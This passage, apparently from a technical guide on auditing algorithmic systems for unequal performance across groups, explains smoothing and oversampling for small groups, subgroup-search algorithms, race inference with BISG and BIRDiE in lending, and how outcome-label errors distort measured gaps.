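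Another remedy is to let small groups borrow strength from the rest of the data. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, do this with a method that survey statisticians developed for small areas:

estimate = γ × (group's own result) + (1 − γ) × (result predicted from the other groups)

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own result, and σ² is the variance of groups' true rates around the prediction. Suppose the predicted miss rate is 10% and true rates typically vary around it by 5 points. If the model misses 15 of 100 cases in one group, γ, the weight on the group's own result, is about 0.74 and the estimate is 13.7%. If it misses three of five cases in another group, γ is about 0.12, so the estimate falls from 60% to about 16%.

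Smoothing a small group's result towards a predicted value usually gives a better estimate. Kawano and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on both of their datasets, though these divided results by type of task or conversation, not by demographic group. However, smoothing also biases the estimate towards the prediction. If the model misses 60% of cases in the small group, smoothing hides the problem the audit was meant to find. An auditor should therefore publish the group's own result next to the smoothed one. *SureMap* (2024) extends the idea to several customers who test the same model on their own data and can share summary results.

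Planned oversampling is the only one of these remedies that adds information about the small group. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans, 500 of them from a minority group, and can pay doctors to label 1,000. A simple random sample would include about 50 from the minority. The hospital could instead label all 500 minority scans and a random 500 of the other 9,500. To estimate overall performance, it would then have to count each labelled scan from outside the minority 19 times, which makes the overall figure less precise. Oversampling also can't add cases the hospital doesn't have, so a hospital with only five true cases in a group has to wait for more or find a partner that has them.

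The hospital must know each scan's chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues showed why, using users' ratings of chatbot replies. They gave rejected replies about twice the chance of entering the sample and did not correct for this in the analysis. As the sample grew, the bias did not shrink, and the confidence intervals narrowed and missed the true value more often. An audit built from complaints has the same problem. So does an audit that labels mainly people with high scores to find more true cases, because the cases a model misses have low scores.

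### Algorithms that search for badly served groups

All of these methods need a list of groups. A search algorithm instead looks for groups that nobody thought to list, so it makes far more comparisons.

Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method for finding exam questions that are unfairly hard for some test-takers. To check whether a model's errors depend on age, the algorithm sorts people by age and keeps a running total of how far each person's error R is from the average:

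W(t) = [1/(σ√n)] × Σ (Rᵢ − average R), summed over the first share t of the n people

σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If errors have nothing to do with age, the total wanders around zero. If the model underestimates everyone under 25, the total drifts steadily in one direction and turns back at 25. A total that strays further than about 1.36 from zero is significant at the 5% level. A second test on the squared errors looks for groups in which the model is erratic rather than consistently too high or too low. FairTree splits the data at the turning point of the most significant feature and repeats the search in each part, correcting for the number of features. It can also use a permutation test, which shuffles people between groups to see how large a difference chance would produce.

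Debelak tested both versions on simulated essay scores. Each falsely reported a gap in about 2% to 5% of the datasets that had none. With 500 essays and a gap of 0.2 points between two groups of equal size, the running-total test detected the gap 94% of the time and the permutation test 9%. Another program, SliceLine, flagged no groups at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it flagged a group in 94% of the datasets that had 100 essays and no gap.

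Gaps affecting small groups remained hard to detect. With a gap of 0.25 points and 500 essays, the running-total test detected the gap 91% of the time when the minority had 100 people but only 32% of the time when it had 50. This drop is consistent with the formula, which gives a typical peak in the running total of about 1.75 for the larger minority and 1.0 for the smaller. The algorithm could also attribute a problem to the wrong feature. When one essay topic was marked unfairly and boys and girls tended to choose different topics, the algorithm always found a problem but identified the cause correctly in only 66% of runs.

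FairTree can search only recorded features. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* describes a method that groups the images themselves. The researchers trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They sorted images into 15 clusters based on the model's predictions and on visual features extracted by a separate, general-purpose model. They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another 22,281. Using separate images matters because a group chosen for its bad results will usually look less bad on new data.

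The detection rate ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, race and type of image. Some of this difference comes from the method, because clustering by the model's own predictions tends to group together images that it classifies as positive, and a group made up entirely of such images has a detection rate of 100% by definition. In the cluster with the 98% rate, the model classified nearly every image as positive and correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients. Forming the clusters from the images alone would give a fairer comparison.

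The validation is more convincing. The researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, so that both were more common in images of enlarged hearts. The method was given no information about the marks but still separated images with neither, either or both. In the unaltered images, many clusters corresponded to something recognisable, most often the angle of the X-ray, but several had no clear explanation. Using a different model to extract the visual features produced different clusters, including one of older patients that had not appeared with the first model. A single search therefore can't rule out other badly served groups.

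One cluster on which the model performed poorly contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases and on non-cases) on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so chance could account for the improvement.

### When an audit fails without a sign

*KAISEN* also tested what happens when an audit's assumptions are wrong. The researchers simulated all the patients, so they knew the cause of every gap.

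The diagnostic under test looks for the cause of a performance gap between groups. It changes the features thought to be proxies for group membership, such as clinical measurements that differ between insurance groups, and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether recorded outcomes disagree with the predictions unusually often in one group, which would suggest bad labels. Both results are compared with those from a matched dataset without the problem. The diagnostic was correct in all 144 tests in which it was given the right features and there was at most one cause.

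The researchers then ran the diagnostic on unrelated features in 48 datasets where the model was causing a gap. It never identified the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12. A hospital acting on those 12 reports would have checked its records while continuing to use the faulty model. Nothing in the output distinguished any of the 48 wrong reports from correct ones. In another 48 datasets with both a faulty model and bad labels, the diagnostic could report only one cause, and it named the model 21 times and the labels 27 times.

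A separate component monitored simulated hospitals for gaps that widened after release. At its middle alarm setting, it caught 40 of 48 changes and raised 27 false alarms. Seven of the eight missed changes came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and all the false alarms came from another. An alarm tuned on one hospital's patients may therefore miss changes at another hospital.

If auditors publish the minimum detectable gap and the list of features they examined, readers can see some of these limits. An auditor can also insert an artificial gap into a copy of the data and check whether the audit finds it. Someone else should choose where to put the gap, because an auditor who puts it in features they already suspect will find it every time, as KAISEN's diagnostic did in its first 144 tests.

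## Missing and mistaken group labels, with lending as the main case

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to which, and most US lenders outside the mortgage market have no record of their applicants' race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally forbids them to ask applicants their race, to keep it out of lending decisions. Mortgages are an exception because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report race. But applicants can decline to answer, and according to *STRATA* (2025), a substantial share of mortgage records don't include race.

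Regulators have inferred race where it is not recorded. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) quotes US guidelines that ask bank examiners to consider such "surrogate methods" for lenders not subject to mortgage reporting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used inferred race in its 2013 case against Ally Bank, a car lender, which settled for $98 million. A congressional committee's staff dismissed the method as junk science. The federal effects test in lending, under which a lender could break the law through unequal results alone, has since ended. But the method is spreading to insurance. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) lists Colorado and New York among the states whose testing frameworks anticipate the use of inferred race.

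### How BISG estimates race

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of a person's race from surname and address, using US census tables. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(k | s) × P(g | k), summed over all groups k

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in that area. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 5) / (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1), or 83%.

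Multiplying the two shares is valid only if surname and address are independent given race. Among White people, for example, those called Smith must be no more likely than others to live in a particular place. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other, and when racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname tables leave out rare names.

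Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. They ran it on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter register records self-reported race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group gave the correct label for 81% of them. Of the voters who had said they were Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as White. The paper reports 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the label's precision, meaning the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

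### Two ways to turn probabilities into a gap

An auditor who has these probabilities can assign each person to the likeliest group and compare the groups as usual. Some auditors assign only people whose probability exceeds a cutoff, such as 80%, and drop the rest. The alternative is weighting, in which everyone counts partly towards each group. The applicant above would count as 0.83 of a Black applicant and 0.17 of a White one. If pᵢ(u) is person i's probability of belonging to group u, and Yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, then

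weighted approval rate for group u = Σ pᵢ(u) × Yᵢ / Σ pᵢ(u)

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) uses a made-up city to compare the two approaches. Of the 100 people in its high-income neighbourhood, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the low-income neighbourhood, the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where people live, so they assign everyone in the high-income neighbourhood a 70% probability of belonging to group A. The table shows the paper's two lending policies and a third that reverses the preference in the second.

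| Lender's policy | Approved in high-income area (A, B) | Approved in low-income area (A, B) | True gap | Hard assignment | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at income | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B over neighbours in A | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Favours A over neighbours in B | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

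The lender that looks only at income approves 70 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Hard assignment treats everyone in the high-income area as group A and everyone else as group B, so the approval rates appear to be 100% and 0%. Weighting credits 70% of the approvals to group A and 30% to group B, which happens to match the true split.

The lender that favours group B approves 49 + 6 = 55 people from group A and 24 + 21 = 45 from group B, so the true gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points. The auditor sees only that 73 people got loans in the high-income area and 27 in the low-income area. Hard assignment, which counts everyone in the high-income area as group A and everyone in the low-income area as group B, gives a gap of 73 − 27 = 46 points. Weighting each area's approval rate by the group probabilities gives 0.7 × 73 + 0.3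 × 27 = 59.2% for group A and 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27 = 40.8% for group B, a gap of 18.4 points.

### When weighting understates a gap

Chen and colleagues proved how far off the weighted estimate will be, however many people are in the data. Let Z be the information used to infer race, here the neighbourhood. For each group u,

weighted rate − true rate → −E[ Cov( 1(A = u), Y | Z ) ] / P(A = u)

The term 1(A = u) is 1 if the person belongs to group u and 0 otherwise. The covariance is positive if members of group u get more approvals than other people with the same Z, and negative if they get fewer. For the lender that favours group B, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Half the population belongs to group A, so the formula gives an error of 0.021/0.5, or +4.2 points, for group A. The same calculation gives −4.2 points for group B. Together,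 the two errors account for the whole difference between 10 and 18.4.

Because of the minus sign in the formula, weighting understates the gap when the lender approves group A more often than neighbours in group B, as in the last row of the table. It sets group A's rate too low and group B's too high, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct this. Weighting therefore makes a lender look better when it treats people with similar addresses differently by race, which is the situation an auditor most wants to detect.

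Weighting is exact if race and the decision are unrelated among people with the same Z. An automated lender is guaranteed to meet this condition if Z includes everything the lending model uses, because the decision then can't vary among people with the same Z. This is useful for testing a model before release, when an auditor can list its inputs. But the auditor would need race probabilities for every combination of surname, address, income and credit history, and census tables don't supply those.

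### The estimates on real records

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded race. The public data omit names, so they inferred race only from the census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Hard assignment overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

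Hard assignment overstated the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants mainly because it picked out those who lived in mostly Black or Hispanic tracts, where approval rates were lower than for members of the same groups elsewhere. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%. The error was smaller at the low cutoff because two larger errors partly cancelled out, so a low cutoff isn't reliably better. Weighting understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where White applicants were more likely than their Black or Hispanic neighbours to get a loan. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the weighted estimate was nearly right, while hard assignment could overstate or understate the gap.

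An auditor can't assume that hard assignment will exaggerate a gap between groups, because mislabelling also mixes the groups, which shrinks the gap. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina's voters to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' by self-reported race and $3.42 higher by inferred race. Mixing alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, because White people labelled Black lower the "Black" average and Black people labelled White raise the "White" average. The gap grew because the errors were not random. People were more likely to be labelled Black in areas with many Black residents, and premiums varied with the same local conditions. After adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $2.27 by inferred race and $1.74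 by self-report. Everyone of the same age and sex in an area had the same premium in these data, so the study probably overstates how much errors linked to location would matter with individual prices.

### Using surnames to recover the gap

McCartan and colleagues replace the assumption behind weighting with a different one. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), allows race to affect the outcome directly. It assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded characteristics. If so, the approval rate for a surname in an area is a mixture of the rates for each race:

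P(Y | s, g) = Σ P(Y | r, g) × P(r | s, g), summed over all groups r

The lender's records give the left-hand side and BISG gives the last term, so the auditor can solve for the approval rate of each race. Suppose an area has 100 applicants with each of two surnames. BISG says that people with one surname are 90% White and 10% Black, and the lender approves 77% of them. People with the other surname are 20% White and 80% Black, and the lender approves 56%. If w and b are the approval rates for White and Black applicants,

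0.9w + 0.1b = 0.77

0.2w + 0.8b = 0.56

The solution is w = 80% and b = 50%, a gap of 30 points. Weighting the same applicants would give rates of about 73% and 58%, a gap of 15 points. Real data contain thousands of surnames, so there are far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits them all with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. One version also uses data from other areas to inform the estimates for areas with few people.

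The validation of BIRDiE used a million North Carolina voters with self-reported race, with party registration as the outcome. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race (true gap) | 54.6 points |
| Weighting | 24.1 points |
| Assigning everyone to the likeliest group | 32.5 points |
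| BIRDiE | 48.5 points |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the error in the weighted estimate, using the same BISG probabilities. But party registration is an unusually good case for it. Weighting does badly there because race is strongly related to party even among neighbours, and BIRDiE's assumption is plausible because there is little reason for two White neighbours' surnames to predict their parties. Lending could be harder, because the assumption fails if a loan officer reacts to names. It also fails if the lender treats people of Chinese and Indian origin differently, since both count as Asian but tend to have different surnames. An auditor can add the likely national origin of each surname to the model and check whether the estimate changes, but can't fully test the assumption without knowing people's race.

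A more direct remedy is to obtain real labels for some applicants and use them to correct the inferences for the others. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) did this with 1.46 million mortgage records from five eastern states. They trained a model to predict race from the census tract, income, loan amount and lending decision, because a refusal is also a clue to race. Their estimates of approval rates were more accurate than the weighted estimates for all four racial groups. They conclude that a small amount of labelled data could help, but they trained the mortgage model on 70% of the records, about a million, so the experiment doesn't show how well a few thousand labels would work.

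### Reporting a range of possible gaps

All of these methods produce a single number by assuming something that the auditor can't check. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate every gap that the data allow without such an assumption. Within each neighbourhood, or for each value of whatever the auditor uses to infer race, the share of people who both belong to group u and got a loan must satisfy

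max(0, P(loan) + P(u) − 1) ≤ P(loan and u) ≤ min(P(loan), P(u))

In the made-up city, the lender that favours group B approved loans for 73 of the 100 people in the high-income area. Group A makes up 70 of those 100 people. All 70 could be among the borrowers, and at least 43 must be, since only 30 people belong to group B. In the low-income area, the 27 loans could all have gone to group A or all to group B. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%, and group B's is between 3% and 57%. Because the total number of loans is fixed, a higher rate for one group means a lower rate for the other, so group A's rate minus group B's could be anywhere from −14 to +94 points.

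With the lender that looks only at income, the range shrinks to a single value, 40 points. Everyone in one area got a loan and nobody in the other did, so a person's area is enough to determine the decision. In general, the range is narrow if the available information predicts either race or the decision almost perfectly.

County and income don't predict either that well. On a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues calculated ranges that all contained the true gap but also contained zero, so the data couldn't show which group had the advantage. Surnames were missing here too, and adding them would probably have narrowed the ranges. These results don't justify reporting the midpoint of a range as an estimate. An auditor could publish the range with the weighted and BIRDiE estimates and state the assumptions behind each. If the range contains zero and the estimates disagree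 about whether the gap is acceptable, the next step is to find better labels.

### Error rates without group labels

Inferring race is even harder when the auditor wants to compare error rates. To compare miss rates, the auditor has to estimate how many true cases each group has and how many of those the system missed. Weighting then requires that, among people with the same name and address, race is unrelated to the combination of decision and true outcome. This condition can fail even if weighting gets the approval gap exactly right.

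Suppose a lender approves half of each group in both neighbourhoods of the made-up city, and everyone it approves is creditworthy. In each neighbourhood, 50% of group A and 60% of group B are creditworthy. The lender refuses none of the creditworthy people in group A but 10 of every 60 in group B, a gap in miss rates of 16.7 points. Weighting finds no gap in approvals, which is correct. But it estimates miss rates of about 7.7% for group A and 10.4% for group B, a gap of less than 3 points.

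The other methods extend to error rates with a similar additional assumption. McCartan and colleagues suggest treating the decision and a measure of creditworthiness as one outcome, with a category for each combination. BIRDiE then estimates how each racial group divides among the categories, and the auditor calculates error rates from those shares. This assumes that, among people of the same race and area, surname is now unrelated to creditworthiness as well as to the decision.

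Kallus and colleagues calculated ranges for detection rates in a medical example. They used records of 4,891 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies greatly between people, and built a model to recommend a high or low dose. Two genes that affect the dose also differ in frequency between racial groups. When race was inferred from these genes alone, the range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others. The range did not show whether the rate was higher for Black or White patients, even when the patients' current medications were also used to infer race. Few lenders will have data that predict race as well as these do.

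### Labels missing for some people

Auditors often have real labels for some people and none for others, and how much this matters depends on why the labels are missing. Suppose a lender refuses 30 of the 200 creditworthy applicants in one group, a miss rate of 15%. If a random half of the 200 state their race, the auditor can expect to find about 15 refusals among 100 people, which is the same rate with a larger margin of error. Now suppose refused applicants are less willing to answer the lender's questions, so that only 10 of the 30 refused applicants state their race, compared with 90 of the 170 approved. The auditor again has 100 labels, but the miss rate appears to be 10%, and asking more people in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

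Labels can also be missing more often in one group than another but at random within each group. Each group's estimated error rate is then still about right, but the estimate from the smaller sample is noisier. An auditor who knows only that 60% of applicants have no recorded race, as in the pymetrics hiring data, can't tell which of these situations applies.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits that recommend one of five ways of training or adjusting a model. The audits covered four prediction tasks based on US census surveys, such as income and employment. Tomar hid the race and sex labels of some or all people and checked whether the recommendation changed. In the random version, everyone was equally likely to lose their labels. In the systematic version, people in the largest group by race and sex were four times as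 likely as others to keep theirs.

| Share of labels kept | Recommendation changed, random loss | Recommendation changed, systematic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |

Systematic loss changed the recommendation more often, although the difference was small when few labels remained. Tomar also reran the audits with every label present and a different random seed, and 53.8% of the pairs of runs disagreed. This doesn't show that missing labels are harmless, because the reruns also drew different samples of people and so varied more than the runs with hidden labels did. More importantly, Tomar hid labels only from the methods that train or adjust the models and kept all of them for measuring the gaps. The study therefore shows only how missing labels affect the choice of a remedy, whereas a real auditor who lacks labels would also measure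 the gaps badly.

Tomar proposes that every such audit disclose nine things:

- the methods it compared, the rule for choosing among them, and any that produced identical predictions;
- how often the recommendation changes when the audit is simply rerun, what share of labels was available, and whether some groups lost more labels than others;
- the gaps for intersectional groups, the accuracy for the worst-served group beside that for everyone, and which group is worst served and how often that changes between runs.

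The accuracy figures are included because the gap between groups can narrow while the model gets worse. One method in the study, setting separate thresholds for each group, reduced the intersectional gap in error rates by 8.7 points but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served group. For an auditor measuring gaps, the most useful items are probably how many people lack labels and why. An audit should also compare the decisions for people with and without labels, since a large difference suggests that the labelled people aren't typical.

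### Self-reported, perceived and inferred groups

Even a complete set of labels can measure the wrong thing. Self-reported labels record how people identify themselves, and are usually best for finding out whether a system makes more errors for members of a group. But a car dealer who adds a markup to a loan may be reacting to how the customer looks, in which case race as judged by an observer is closer to what drives the decision. Annotators' judgments of skin tone served a similar purpose in the tests of pedestrian detectors, because a camera records how people look.

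BISG measures what a person's name and address suggest about their race. That is usually a substitute for self-reported race, but sometimes it is the right thing to measure. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reads job applications on paper and may be influenced by names and addresses. If the auditor infers race from everything the manager saw, weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the gap between racial groups.

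An auditor who compares two kinds of label should therefore expect some disagreement even if neither contains mistakes. *STRATA* cites research by Greenwald and colleagues in which errors in BISG reduced the measured approval gap in small-business lending by as much as 43%. According to Xin and colleagues, that research used race judged from images as its benchmark. The 43% figure is good evidence that BISG can miss differences in how lenders treat people who look Black or White, but the reduction could be larger or smaller if the benchmark were self-reported race.

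### The dispute over collecting labels

The strongest objection to asking people their race is that the answer could be used against them. A lender that has applicants' race on file could discriminate deliberately, and a thief or a future government could misuse the same records. Kallus and colleagues cite fear of discrimination as one reason patients are reluctant to tell health insurers their race. Data-protection law also imposes duties on anyone who holds this information.

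Inferring race doesn't avoid the problem, though. BISG assigns every applicant a racial label based on their name and address without asking them, so they can't opt out as they could by declining to answer a question about race. The label is also wrong more often for Black people than for White people. In the North Carolina data, 35% of Black voters got a wrong label, compared with 9% of White voters.

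To limit the risk of collecting labels, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that lenders ask for them only after making the decision, so that the answer can't influence it. However, people who have just been refused a loan may not reply, which would distort the miss rate as described above. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also favour laws that require organisations to collect demographic data for a stated purpose, and cite a provision of the 2010 Affordable Care Act that requires this to measure disparities in healthcare.

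An audit can rely on volunteers because it doesn't need to know every applicant's race. A few hundred true cases in each group can be enough to detect a gap of 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues note that Regulation B already lets lenders invite applicants to state their race, provided that the answer doesn't affect the application and serves only to check compliance. Before release, a developer could also recruit paid volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did for its face-recognition tests, and ask them for their race and for permission to run their financial records through the model. Volunteers may differ from ordinary applicants, so the auditor should compare their incomes and credit histories with those of the lender's customers and reweight the sample if necessary.

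A trusted third party could keep the labels from the lender. Applicants would give their race to the third party, the lender would send it decisions under the same reference numbers, and it would return only the rates for each group. Encryption could in principle let the parties calculate a gap without either of them seeing both the labels and the decisions, although Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that lenders lacked secure protocols for this. Group rates can still reveal decisions about individuals. If a group has two applicants and its published approval rate is zero, anyone who knows who they are can tell that both were refused. The third party would have to withhold results for very small groups or combine several months of decisions before publishing them.

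## Errors in outcomes and inputs

Auditors calculate error rates by comparing a system's output with outcome labels. If those labels are wrong, an audit can mismeasure a gap even when it has a correct group label for everyone. The system's inputs can also be wrong, which can lead it to make more mistakes about one group than another. Four faults are common:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The outcome measures the wrong thing | A hospital uses what a patient's care cost to judge how ill the patient was |
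| Somebody recorded the outcome wrongly | A patient has diabetes, but no doctor has diagnosed it |
| The outcome is known only for people who were selected | A lender can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| An instrument reads some groups badly | A device overestimates blood oxygen in people with darker skin |

### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were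 in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score at which patients were selected automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

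The scores were misleading because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

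The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps went in only one direction and used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly.

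Ragnedda and Ruiu wrongly present the 46.5% as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. A separate experiment, in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, is a better guide to that effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted cost and 26.7% under the one that predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up.

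Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health.

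### Cases missing from the records

An audit can also choose the right outcome but rely on inaccurate records of it. Suppose a model finds 180 of the 200 true cases among 1,000 people and raises 40 false alarms among the other 800. The hospital has recorded only 150 of the 200 cases, so the auditors count the other 50 as healthy. The effect on the measured error rates depends on which 50 cases are missing.

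| | Complete records | 50 cases missing at random | 50 cases missing, including all 20 the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Recorded cases the model found | 180 | 135 | 150 |
| Measured miss rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Recorded non-cases | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| Recorded non-cases the model flagged | 40 | 85 | 70 |
| Measured false alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 8% |

If the cases are missing at random, the measured miss rate is still right, but the measured false alarm rate doubles because 45 people whom the model correctly flagged are listed as healthy and count as false alarms. If the missing cases include everyone the model missed, the model appears to find every case. This can happen when the model and the records miss the same people. People who rarely see a doctor have few warning signs on file, so the model gives them low scores, and nobody diagnoses them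 either.

Suppose the model performs equally well for both groups, but the records are complete for group A and have one of these faults for group B. Depending on the fault, the auditors will report either that false alarms are twice as common in group B or that the model never misses a case in that group.

In the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores, the outcome labels recorded later arrests, not later crimes. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, cite evidence that Americans of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, but that some states have imprisoned Black men on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate for white men. If police caught a smaller share of white reoffenders, some white defendants whom ProPublica counted as false alarms had reoffended. The actual false alarm rate for white defendants would then probably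 be lower than the published one, and the gap between Black and white defendants wider.

Recording errors can create a false performance gap between groups with different base rates, even when the errors are equally common in every group. Suppose clerks enter a random 5% of outcomes the wrong way round, and the model's true error rates in every group are 10% for misses and 5% for false alarms.

| True cases per 1,000 people | True miss rate | Measured miss rate |
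|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 71% |
| 200 | 10% | 25% |
| 500 | 10% | 14% |

In the group with 20 true cases, the clerks record 49 healthy people as cases. The model correctly leaves most of them unflagged, and the audit counts each of those decisions as a miss.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Label errors can be common. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites a check of 1,000 items from a Google emotion dataset that found errors in 30%. To measure how such errors affect audits, Adebayo and colleagues took datasets on subjects such as income, employment and online comments, treated the existing labels as correct, and flipped some of them at random.

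In one experiment, researchers kept each model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels. On every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income dataset, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In another experiment, they flipped training labels instead and tested the models on correct labels. Errors in only 5% of the training labels could significantly change the results for the smallest groups. The researchers suggest that large groups are less affected because they still have enough correct labels for a model to learn from.

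That explanation is plausible for training labels but doesn't cover test labels. Randomly flipping the same share of test labels in each group makes a small group's results noisier, but it shouldn't shift them further on average just because the group is small. Base rates may be part of the reason. If 10% of labels are flipped, a true risk of 10% will appear to be 18%, while a true risk of 50% will still appear to be 50%. The same change in calibration error is also a larger percentage change if the original error was small.

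Adebayo and colleagues also tested training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, on a set of altered images in which the smaller group made up 30%. The methods kept calibration stable for the larger group when fewer than about 25% of the labels were wrong, but even low error rates affected calibration for the smaller group. All of these experiments used random errors. Real errors often follow a pattern, as when one group sees doctors less often, and could distort an audit more.

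### Which comparisons survive which errors

Wrong labels can also make unequal performance look equal. Wang and colleagues give an example with 400 people in group A and 600 in group B. All of group A's labels are right, and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A developer trains a model to have equal detection rates according to these labels, and it appears to find 50% of the cases in each group. It actually finds 50% in group A and 67% in group B. Without the requirement for equal rates, the best single model would have found all of group A's cases and still 67% of group B's, so the requirement harmed group A without helping group B.

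Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out more generally which kinds of equality between groups still hold under which data errors. In their analysis, a lender uses faulty records of past applicants to set a threshold for each group, so that one chosen rate is equal across groups in those records. It then applies the thresholds to people whose true outcomes are known. The detection rate is the share of creditworthy applicants the lender approves, and the false alarm rate is the share of other applicants it approves.

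| Error in the records | Equal selection rates | Equal detection rates | Equal false alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group are listed as bad risks | Survive | Survive | Fail |
| Some bad risks in the advantaged group are listed as creditworthy | Survive | Generally fail | Survive |
| Scores are too low for everyone in the disadvantaged group | Fail | Fail | Fail |
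| Scores are too low only for creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group | Fail | Fail | Survive |

The label errors don't affect selection rates, which don't depend on outcomes. The error in the top row doesn't affect detection rates either, because creditworthy people are equally likely to be mislabelled whatever their score. The miss rate stayed at 10% for the same reason when cases went missing at random. If creditworthy people with low scores were more likely to be mislabelled, the detection rates would no longer be reliable.

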